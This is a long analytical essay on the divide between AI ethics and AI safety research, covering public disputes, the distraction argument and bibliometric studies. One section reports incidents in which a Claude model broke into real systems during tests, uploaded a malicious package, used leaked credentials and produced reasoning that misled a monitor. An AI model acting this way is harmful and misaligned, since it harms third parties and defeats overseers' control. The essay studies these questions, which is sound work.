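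The first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused mainly on the misuse of the most capable models and the loss of control over them. More than a hundred trade unions, charities and other groups complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. In London that week Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, asked whether it is not existential for an older person to lose their health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley covered both communities' subjects, mentioning bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm, and the complaint was mainly about who took part in the summit.

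### "TESCREAL" and the replies

In April 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed and colleagues' study. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that expect technology to transform humanity. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres says the acronym was convenient because the same people kept appearing in several of the movements and listing every connection had become unmanageable. Gebru says in the same piece that she was mainly interested in the link to eugenics.

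Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, grew out of these movements, which themselves grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. On this account, safety researchers and the people racing to build AGI share an intellectual lineage. Torres has argued elsewhere that even those who now want to slow down can't be trusted, because they would rejoin the race once they thought alignment was solved. Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of this history, that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can write a safety test for one that is supposed to do everything.

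Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the pause letter and places himself mostly on the safety side, replied in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He called the historical argument "grievance archaeology" and pointed out that Gebru and Torres had shortened a quotation from Hinton. Hinton had called replacement by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but had added that these were already happening and "need to be confronted urgently". Gebru and Torres left out the addition, which made Hinton seem not to care. The technology publication Pirate Wires replied more crudely to an earlier talk in which Gebru had made the argument. Its article, *Robots are Racist*, accused her of lying when she described men who had spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it.

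Torres's account of the family is partly right. Häggström concedes that the heads of the leading labs endorse safety but race ahead anyway, and that for years proposals to slow AI down were close to taboo among safety researchers. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, and people can fear losing control of AI without having read any transhumanist writing.

### Lines drawn from the safety side

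Häggström concluded that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected the two sides to accuse each other about equally. He reported that safety researchers almost never complain to him about ethicists' work. On the safety side, he found only Hinton's comparison and occasional snide remarks from Eliezer Yudkowsky, including one on Twitter in December 2020.

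Published texts would contain less contempt from safety researchers than from ethics researchers even if both sides felt it equally, because safety researchers seem to have expressed theirs mostly in conversation, forum comments and short posts. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects each side's complaints about the other. In it, people in AI ethics describe safety researchers who dismissed their concerns as a fight over status or as politically one-sided "pet issues", and who gloated over their own press coverage. An earlier version, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), adds "dumb" to these dismissals and reports that safety researchers went to ethics conferences and questioned people about why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. The questioners probably thought this was normal, but it felt like an interrogation.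 Bristow and colleagues withheld several references to protect individuals, so outsiders can't check some of the worst remarks.

The safety side has faced insults too. Ethics researchers and their allies have called its concerns a fetish, a pseudo-religion and "wishful worries", and have called language models "spicy autocorrect".

Safety researchers treat ethics work as minor more often than they attack it. Some compare a sole focus on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Others see the real problem as technical and leave the social part to someone else, although much fairness research is as mathematical as anything in alignment. Researchers can also avoid the other field by posting on the Alignment Forum and never submitting to FAccT. Gieryn's concept of boundary-work covers rhetoric, so it excludes this silence, but the effect can be much the same. The safety community also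 has ample money and access to governments, so it has little reason to ask a poorer community to leave the debate.

Häggström's essay says that AI ethicists rarely answer the case for existential risk, that the answers they do give are poor, and that one should therefore look for psychological explanations. He suggests that they have mocked science fiction so often that they came to believe their own jokes, and that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups can't easily make sense of a danger that kills everyone equally. He calls this the most speculative part of the essay. The inference is weak, because ethicists who find the claim far-fetched may rarely answer it simply because they think its supporters have to prove it. His typical example of a bad answer also comes from a debate in which he took part. Gebru and Torres make a similar move when they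 explain their opponents' beliefs by the intellectual ancestry of those beliefs.

### How well boundary-work fits

Most of these episodes fit one of Gieryn's three purposes: expanding authority, monopolising it or protecting autonomy.

| Episode | What was at stake | Closest purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford's 2016 essay | Attention and funding while the White House prepared its report | Expansion |
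| Gebru's departure from Google | Freedom to publish criticism of an employer's products | Autonomy |
| Piper's report | Little, for a journalist | None |
| Aaronson's lecture | Whether alignment counts as a science | Expansion |
| Gebru's Wired essay | Donors' money and the name "AI safety" | Monopoly |
| Pause letter | Control over the largest training runs | Expansion |
| Reply to the pause letter | Who advises lawmakers | Monopoly |
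| Extinction statement | A place among governments' priorities | Expansion |
| Bletchley summit | Seats at the table | Expansion, by both sides |
| TESCREAL paper | The moral standing of the whole safety field | Monopoly |

Self-interest explains the public contrasts between the two fields a little too easily, because almost anyone who speaks publicly about a field wants something for it. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) goes further and argues that factional battles lie behind almost all the testimony and manifestos about AI. A stricter test of the explanation is whether the contrasts soften in technical work, and whether people describe their own field differently depending on which rival they are comparing it with.

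The harshest statements appeared in newspapers, magazines and open letters, and the tone was milder in research papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, includes a few friendly lines about fairness. The exception is the TESCREAL paper, which appeared in a scholarly journal, though in an issue about power in AI.

As with Tyndall, both sides also describe themselves differently to suit the occasion, and each description is true. Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument for AI safety is valid, but he no longer likes to use it in public, because it may sound roundabout or unhurried to an ethicist when he could simply say that AI might kill everyone within years. On the ethics side, Gebru's Wired essay and the reply to the pause letter both mention that the "Stochastic Parrots" paper was peer-reviewed, a useful contrast with rivals who publish on forums. Inside Google, where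 the rival was an engineering culture, Gebru and Mitchell had instead pressed for hiring sociologists and anthropologists.

Much of the quarrel would remain even if nobody had anything to gain. Bristow and colleagues think it stems partly from a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who puts the chance near zero can reasonably call research on it a waste, whoever pays for it, and someone who puts it at one in ten can reasonably be alarmed by that dismissal. When Mitchell asked what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", or when Bender said the letter exaggerated what models could do, they were disagreeing about facts. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the charge of exaggeration is now far harder to sustain, though this doesn't answer the complaints about labour and data. But no discovery about AI could settle claims about who the other side is, such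 as Crawford's about affluent white men or the forum commenter's about "wokeism".

Bristow and colleagues argue that the two camps are stereotypes. People combine views that the stereotypes keep apart, for example on whether AI companies hold too much power or whether anyone should be able to download powerful models. Some people on the left and some on the right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously, which makes Aaronson's political sorting doubtful. Both communities also tend to think that companies neglect responsibility and need regulation. This is a good argument against treating the camps as an accurate description of what people believe. But a stereotype can still influence whom people invite, cite or hire, and Bristow and colleagues fear that this one could become self-fulfilling.

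### New opponents

Since late 2023, journalists have more often drawn a line with accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, on one side. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explained Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive that November as a clash between accelerationists and "doomers". Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) also puts accelerationists on one side of the industry's argument about safety and regulation. Häggström would like ethics and safety to unite against them, but he admits that people have proposed every possible pairing of the three groups. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (no relation to the Google team's leader) argued together that existential risk was not real.

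Safety researchers have also begun to draw lines among themselves. The LessWrong post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* divides them by whether they want to prevent the creation of superintelligence, at least for now. One commenter objected that the title emphasised polarisation. Another welcomed the split, saying the old alliance had grouped together people with very different aims.

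The Future of Life Institute has taken up more of the harms that its critics accused it of ignoring. A week before the Bletchley summit, it published a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice on "both present harms and emerging threats" (*FLI Open Letters*). In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and create a form for families to report harm from AI companion apps.

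## What they disagree about, and whether one concern crowds out the other

People often describe the disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety as a choice between near-term and long-term risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use these terms for four different distinctions and sometimes switch between them within a single definition. The four are capabilities (today's systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (immediate effects on society or much later ones), certainty (well-understood problems or speculative ones) and extremity (harms of every size or mainly the largest).

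Each of these is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, software that lenders use today could entrench an inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such questions because neither label fits them.

The near-term and long-term labels also lead people to rebut claims their opponents didn't make. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's case for existential risk with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Predicted dates have since become even less useful for telling the camps apart. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years,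 and Häggström proposed dropping the two labels.

### Evidence, the source of harm and moral weight

Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the division comes from a tension between how certain a harm is and how extreme it is, since the largest harms are usually ones nobody has yet seen. Risk analysts commonly compare risks by multiplying the size of each loss by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance comes to eight. How extinction ranks against other harms therefore depends on a probability that nobody can estimate by counting past cases.

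Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that one can only judge how plausible the papers' future scenarios are, not prove or disprove them. They found that the papers made many bold claims with little support and rarely discussed companies, infrastructure or politics. They searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, so their sample probably misses many experiments on actual models that AI safety researchers posted on forums.

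In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, argues that with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. This puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk, as a medicines regulator does when it requires proof of safety before allowing a sale. A court, by contrast, requires proof of damage before it awards compensation. Two people who agree on every known fact about AI could still disagree about which standard applies to it.

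The two communities might also disagree about where the harm comes from. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the account most common in AI safety, in which people give a system a faulty objective because they cannot specify exactly what they want. King Midas made this mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Staying switched on and acquiring resources would help a sufficiently capable system whatever its objective, so it might resist correction.

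Bareis and colleagues look instead at monopolies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Suppose a landlord buys software to predict which tenants will fall behind on the rent, then evicts those tenants early. The software may do exactly what the landlord wanted, so specifying its objective more precisely would not help the tenants.

Some critics of AI safety argue that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, selfishness or poor regulation, so work on those failings would address both current harms and the risk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that any harm from technology can be traced to a human failing if one follows the decisions back far enough, which makes the claim true but uninformative. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying the extreme scenarios.

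Moral views probably explain less of the division than people assume. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention the views that we owe more to people alive now than to future people, and that we should help the worst off first. Someone with the second view is likely to work on AI and social justice. But human extinction within a decade or two would kill people alive today, including the worst off, so a person could hold both views and still put AI safety first if they thought extinction that soon was likely enough.

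### The distraction argument, step by step

People who say that existential risk distracts from present harms seldom spell out the steps. The argument needs four:

1. The attention, money and legislative time available for AI's harms are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of them.
3. It takes them from present harms and not from some other subject.
4. Present harms therefore get less action than they otherwise would.

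All four are empirical claims. The conclusion that people should talk less about extinction also depends on how likely extinction is and how much weight each kind of harm deserves. If the danger is real, it may justify some distraction.

The first step is true, but a limited supply of attention can still change in size. Häggström uses *A* for the attention that AI safety gets, *B* for the attention that AI ethics gets and *C* for their sum, so *B* = *C* − *A*. If *C* is fixed, AI ethics loses as much attention as AI safety gains. But alarming news may make people care more about AI in general. *C* then grows, and AI ethics loses attention only if *C* grows by less than *A* does.

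Extinction may also capture less attention than the second step implies. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with the research literature and reports that journalists concentrate on tangible effects on society, such as misuse, misinformation, and economic and environmental harm. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, strained relationships or mental health. The paper is partly advice to campaigners, and it recommends talking about nearer harms.

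### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best direct test of the third step is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich. Between February and June 2024, they ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

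The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
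| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and they adjusted the *P* values because with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only one of the seven results is in the direction that critics fear. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. That result just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. In an earlier, preliminary experiment that Häggström cites, people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of tackling problems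 in AI ethics.

The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper is firmer than these numbers justify. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which overstates the findings.

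Survey respondents can rate bias and extinction as equally serious, but a foundation with a fixed budget, a parliamentary committee with limited time or a department with one post to fill has to choose between them. Few people make these choices, and they may be influenced more by colleagues, donors or lobbyists than by public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It contrasts the experiments with the view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

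Whether funding for one field reduces funding for the other depends on where the money comes from. Philanthropists who came to AI through effective altruism would probably not have paid for discrimination audits instead, so most of their AI safety funding takes nothing away from AI ethics. But applicants from both fields may compete for the same public research grants and university posts.

### What happened to money and laws

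AI ethics did not lose attention or resources in 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement were published. Häggström describes a comparison of several proxies for both, which points to a substantial net gain for AI ethics after that spring. Swoboda and colleagues cite the same comparison, which found steady or growing Google searches and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. They add that the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

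But ChatGPT had made AI an everyday topic only a few months earlier. It may have raised interest in both fields, so totals for one year cannot rule out that AI ethics gained attention but still received less than it would have without the talk of extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct the distraction argument from what critics have written in the press. In this version, talk of existential risk leads to hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future and makes politicians legislate for systems that don't yet exist. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment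 and the worry about existential risk. Executives have also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, usually by playing risks down.

Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument "largely unsupported", though they concede that some trade-offs may exist. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. Much of their evidence consists of single cases that can be read in more than one way. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians are still paying attention to present harms. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who say that proposals like the vetoed bill steered American debate towards speculative threats. Even a bill that fails takes up hearings and staff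 time. Settling the matter would require an estimate of what legislators would otherwise have done with that time.

### The complaint in reverse

People have asked Bengio to stop discussing catastrophic risk because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". He answered that hardly anyone tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of children in forced labour. Safety researchers seldom make the same request of AI ethicists, but some think the problems they themselves study are far larger than any present ones. On that view, work on bias takes experts and regulators away from preventing a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the example of cleaning biased and toxic text out of training data, which is worthwhile under some models of present risk but would not help under some models of existential risk.

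AI ethicists and their allies can reply that work on present harms also reduces the larger danger. Bareis and colleagues argue that any future with AI will develop from how companies and governments embed it in society now. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that a dangerous system would have to pass several natural checkpoints, where researchers could reduce the risk by addressing pressing, tangible problems. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligent system might manipulate the people in charge of them. In *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini calls the extreme risks "just another point on the same spectrum" as the others and asks the two coalitions to work together.

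Another complaint is that if the problem is who owns AI and who has power over whom, engineers have no quantity to reduce, and they may feel that criticism has replaced solutions. But some problems can't be formulated well in technical terms. In the landlord's case, the remedy may be a law against such evictions, and a fairness score for the software could make the practice look respectable.

### Whether the risks are still speculative

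In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI, just as he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody could yet work productively on either problem. That comparison is hard to defend after the incidents of 2026.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, registered an account on the public repository that supplies most Python software and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's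 database.

Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Its researchers then edited the evidence the model saw and re-ran it from various points in the record. When there were clearer signs that the internet was real, the model admitted possible harm more often but acted almost the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

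Safety researchers had long predicted that a system might pursue its task in ways its designers would reject, and that tests before release might not reveal this. Both happened in this case, and Anthropic could study the first by experiment. Anthropic also found that the model's reasoning could mislead an automated monitor, which flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about half of them when researchers removed the reasoning. The objection that such risks can't be tested therefore no longer applies to these parts of the theory.

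Extinction would require much more. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its products, and The Next Web pointed out that none of them had decided to break out. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, so training may reduce the behaviour. These findings don't show how likely a far more capable system would be to escape control permanently.

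In the usual extinction scenario, AI also speeds up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, examines that possibility but not the incidents. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

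People who trace harm to institutions can also find support in the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Anthropic chose the version without them, which scored slightly worse on alignment tests but was much more usable, according to employees. The company now says that removing the exercises was probably a mistake.

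## What the publication record shows

Open letters and essays mainly show what the best-known members of AI ethics and AI safety think of each other. Two studies of published papers give a better picture of how the thousands of other researchers work. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom and found two groups that seldom work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what the papers are about and found many subjects in common. Both findings hold up in part, but they are less clear than their headline figures suggest.

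### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with all 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover natural language processing, and three are specialised: FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The researchers drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". The 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword went on to a second filter.

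Keyword searches catch many irrelevant papers. In a trial on 225 papers that the researchers had sorted by hand, the false-positive rate was 41% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and discard papers whose main subject was neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

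Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords from both lists. A paper with only safety keywords is "pure safety", one with only ethics keywords is "pure ethics", and one with both is "mixed". Only 9.5% of papers are mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together. They dropped everyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 authors, and linked any two who had written a paper together.

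Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that about five in six ties join people from the same side. To judge this figure, one needs to know what it would be if researchers chose their co-authors without regard to field. The network has 1,233 pure-safety authors and 1,003 pure-ethics authors, or 55.1% and 44.9% of the 2,236 pure authors. The chance that a random pair comes from the same side is

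0.551² + 0.449² ≈ 0.304 + 0.201 = 0.505

Random mixing would give a homophily of about 50%. Mark Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* describes a coefficient that corrects for this. It is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when they connect only within their own group. Here it is (0.831 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.66. Newman got 0.586 for American college sports teams, which play most of their games inside their own conference. On this measure, the two research communities are slightly more separate than those conferences.

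### The missing half of the authors

The sum leaves out 2,328 mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The 83.1% cannot refer only to collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", as Roytburg and Miller describe it, because under their definitions homophily among those authors would be 100%. Every paper in the collection contains a keyword from at least one list, and that keyword counts towards the scores of all its authors. If a pure-safety author and a pure-ethics author wrote a paper together, at least one of them would no longer be pure, so two pure authors from opposite sides can never have a tie.

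The ties that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller presumably placed each of these on the side they lean towards. Their other figures fit this. Homophily is 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. Together these give exactly 83.1% if there is no third group of authors and every tie is within safety, within ethics, or between the two.

Half of all regular authors are labelled mixed, but an author can get that label without working in both fields. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so someone with ten fairness papers becomes mixed by mentioning interpretability in one of them. The 83.1% figure also overstates how much the two groups avoid each other, because co-authors get the same score from the paper they share, which makes their labels more alike even if they chose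 each other at random. A better test would label researchers by something other than their joint work, such as their other papers or the subject of their doctorate.

The labels also describe a paper's topic rather than its authors' allegiances. A paper on making chatbots harder to jailbreak counts as safety even if its authors have never thought about extinction. The collection leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much AI safety research appears, so the safety authors it includes are probably the ones closest to mainstream academia.

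Sharing a conference evidently isn't enough to get ethics and safety researchers to write together, a point Roytburg and Miller don't stress. FAccT and AIES supplied only 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, so at least half of the pure-ethics papers appeared at general conferences that safety researchers also attend.

### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the chains of co-authors that connect the two sides. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ben connects Ana to Chloe. For pairs with one author on each side, they found the shortest chain and noted who was on it. The 1% of authors with the most connections were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors. They conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a few people and could easily collapse.

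Their comparison figures mostly undercut this. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the ties alone, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. Only about five percentage points of the concentration are therefore related to the division. The rest comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone. When they instead rewired the ties but kept the number per author the same, the figure fell to 38.3%, so how researchers cluster matters more than which side they are on.

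They also report that after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell to zero, as it did in the shuffled and rewired networks. One per cent of 4,564 is about 46 people, who had presumably all been removed by then.

Even within AI safety, the research community depends on a few people to connect it. In the LessWrong post *What holds AI safety together?*, social science doctoral students map co-authorship among 1,815 people, using 200 safety papers that the students chose by hand from reading lists and forums. More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. Less than a tenth of them had worked at more than one institution, but this group makes up over 60% of the authors best placed to link others. The students call AI safety a "trading zone" where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing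 power and legitimacy. Galison's concept of a trading zone also requires a simplified shared language, which co-authorship can't reveal. Commenters pointed out that 200 papers is a small sample and reflects what one circle considers important.

The distances between researchers show a similar pattern. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were assigned at random. Their breakdown by type of pair makes this difference harder to interpret.

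| Within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to have a link to a safety author than to another ethics author. AI ethics is scattered, perhaps because it draws on so many disciplines, and some of the apparent distance between the two fields is distance within AI ethics. At seven steps, pairs with one author from each field are linked only one percentage point less often than the average for same-field pairs, and the difference is not statistically significant.

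When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that a small group of people connects the two communities. Prolific authors have more chances to match keywords from both lists, which may account for some of the rise. Because the study pools six years into one network, it can't show whether the division is growing or shrinking.

### What the papers are about

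Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied research topics rather than researchers. For AI ethics, they used all 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES since 2018. AI safety has no such conferences, so they combined 383 papers from their own earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), with 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The earlier review covered only peer-reviewed work, leaving out preprints and forum posts. The added papers include many preprints but no forum posts.

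The researchers listed the risks and remedies that each field studies, with 60 risks and 79 remedies for ethics and 56 risks and 70 remedies for safety. One of them then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories. This annotator categorized the papers using only the lists from each paper's own field, and also using the lists from both fields. An ethics paper that fits a category from the safety lists is a sign of overlap.

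They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study: models that nobody can explain, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, changes in the data, and malicious use. The shared remedies include learning people's values, auditing, protecting privacy, and defending models against attack. (They also sort responses to the division into four modes, from confrontation to "critical bridging".) But paper counts in roughly matching categories show that the two fields share some of these subjects far more equally than others.

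| Subject | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate explanations of models | 152 | 132 |
| Learning what people value or prefer | 114 | 122 |
| Audits | 153 | 150 |
| Coping with changed data | 78 | 217 |
| Jailbreaking | 7 | 82 |
| Machine unlearning | 1 | 20 |
| Design with the people affected | 290 | no category |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | no category | 22 |

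The categories don't match exactly. For instance, the safety figure for audits includes risk assessments, and the ethics figure for jailbreaking includes cyberattacks. Even so, explanation, values and auditing are substantial subjects in both fields, while jailbreaking and unlearning can only loosely be called shared.

The gaps also differ in size. About one ethics paper in six involves affected people in designing a system, an approach that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say is almost completely absent from AI safety. They also say that AI ethics does not study how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but only about one safety paper in eighty does. The technique is recent, and its absence from AI ethics is much weaker evidence of the division.

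Few of the safety papers in this sample address the fears that dominate the public dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count 37 papers on AI that improves itself and 34 on systems that resist being switched off, against 282 on "suboptimal modeling choices". By contrast, 843 of the AI ethics papers, nearly half, concern bias in automated decisions.

The safety figures may partly reflect where the papers came from. The 35 organisations include Google Research and Meta, which publish a great deal of ordinary machine learning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples for the category "malicious deepfake" include *Consistency Models*, which introduced a faster way of generating images. They picked their examples at random from each category, so this is unlikely to be the only such case. Comparing papers collected by conference with papers collected by employer will also show differences unrelated to the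 two communities.

Only one person annotated the papers, so there is no way to know whether another reader would have sorted them similarly. Titles and abstracts also leave out much of what a paper does, and an abstract that promises "human-centred safety" might introduce a study in which nobody spoke to a user. The overlap probably looks too small because the researchers left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which considers an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They found it unclear what the term means in practice.

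### Are the two literatures converging?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to turn each abstract into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists for safety papers were to those for ethics papers. The average similarity has risen over the years, but only safety papers have moved closer to the other field's average paper.

AI writing tools may explain part of the recent rise. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people's writing became more alike when they used language models. Science as a whole may be affected. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) examined more than 26,000 papers in eight fields, from astrophysics to psychology, and measured how much of each paper's text closely resembles work from the previous five years. The share averaged 0.43% in 2015–2020 and reached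 1.34% in 2025. It is still small, but it has roughly tripled, and it rose in every field.

Doron-Arad and Mossel call language models a plausible contributor but do not claim to have found the cause. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so something else must have started it. Their measure also differs from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's because it detects closely matching passages rather than general similarity between abstracts. To find out whether ethics and safety are converging specifically with each other, someone would have to measure whether each is becoming more like an unrelated field, such as robotics, at the same rate.

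Only one side moved, which writing tools can't easily explain. A more likely reason is that safety researchers changed what they study. Many older safety papers are about agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, which have little to do with FAccT's subjects. Once safety researchers turned to chatbots that millions of people use, their abstracts would have started to mention users, harmful content and social effects, even if the researchers had never read an ethics paper.

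Two groups can also stay apart while their subjects converge, because they react to the same technology at the same time but bring different questions to it. Hidalgo (2015), in *Disconnected, fragmented, or united?*, describes a similar case in the study of networks, which social scientists and natural scientists pursued separately for decades. Hidalgo attributes the separation to their different goals. Social scientists wanted to explain how a particular setting shapes people's ties and what follows from those ties, while natural scientists wanted patterns that hold in any network. Similarly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that ethics researchers want explanations of a model so that people can hold someone accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures. A referee from one field could therefore reasonably consider a paper from the other irrelevant.

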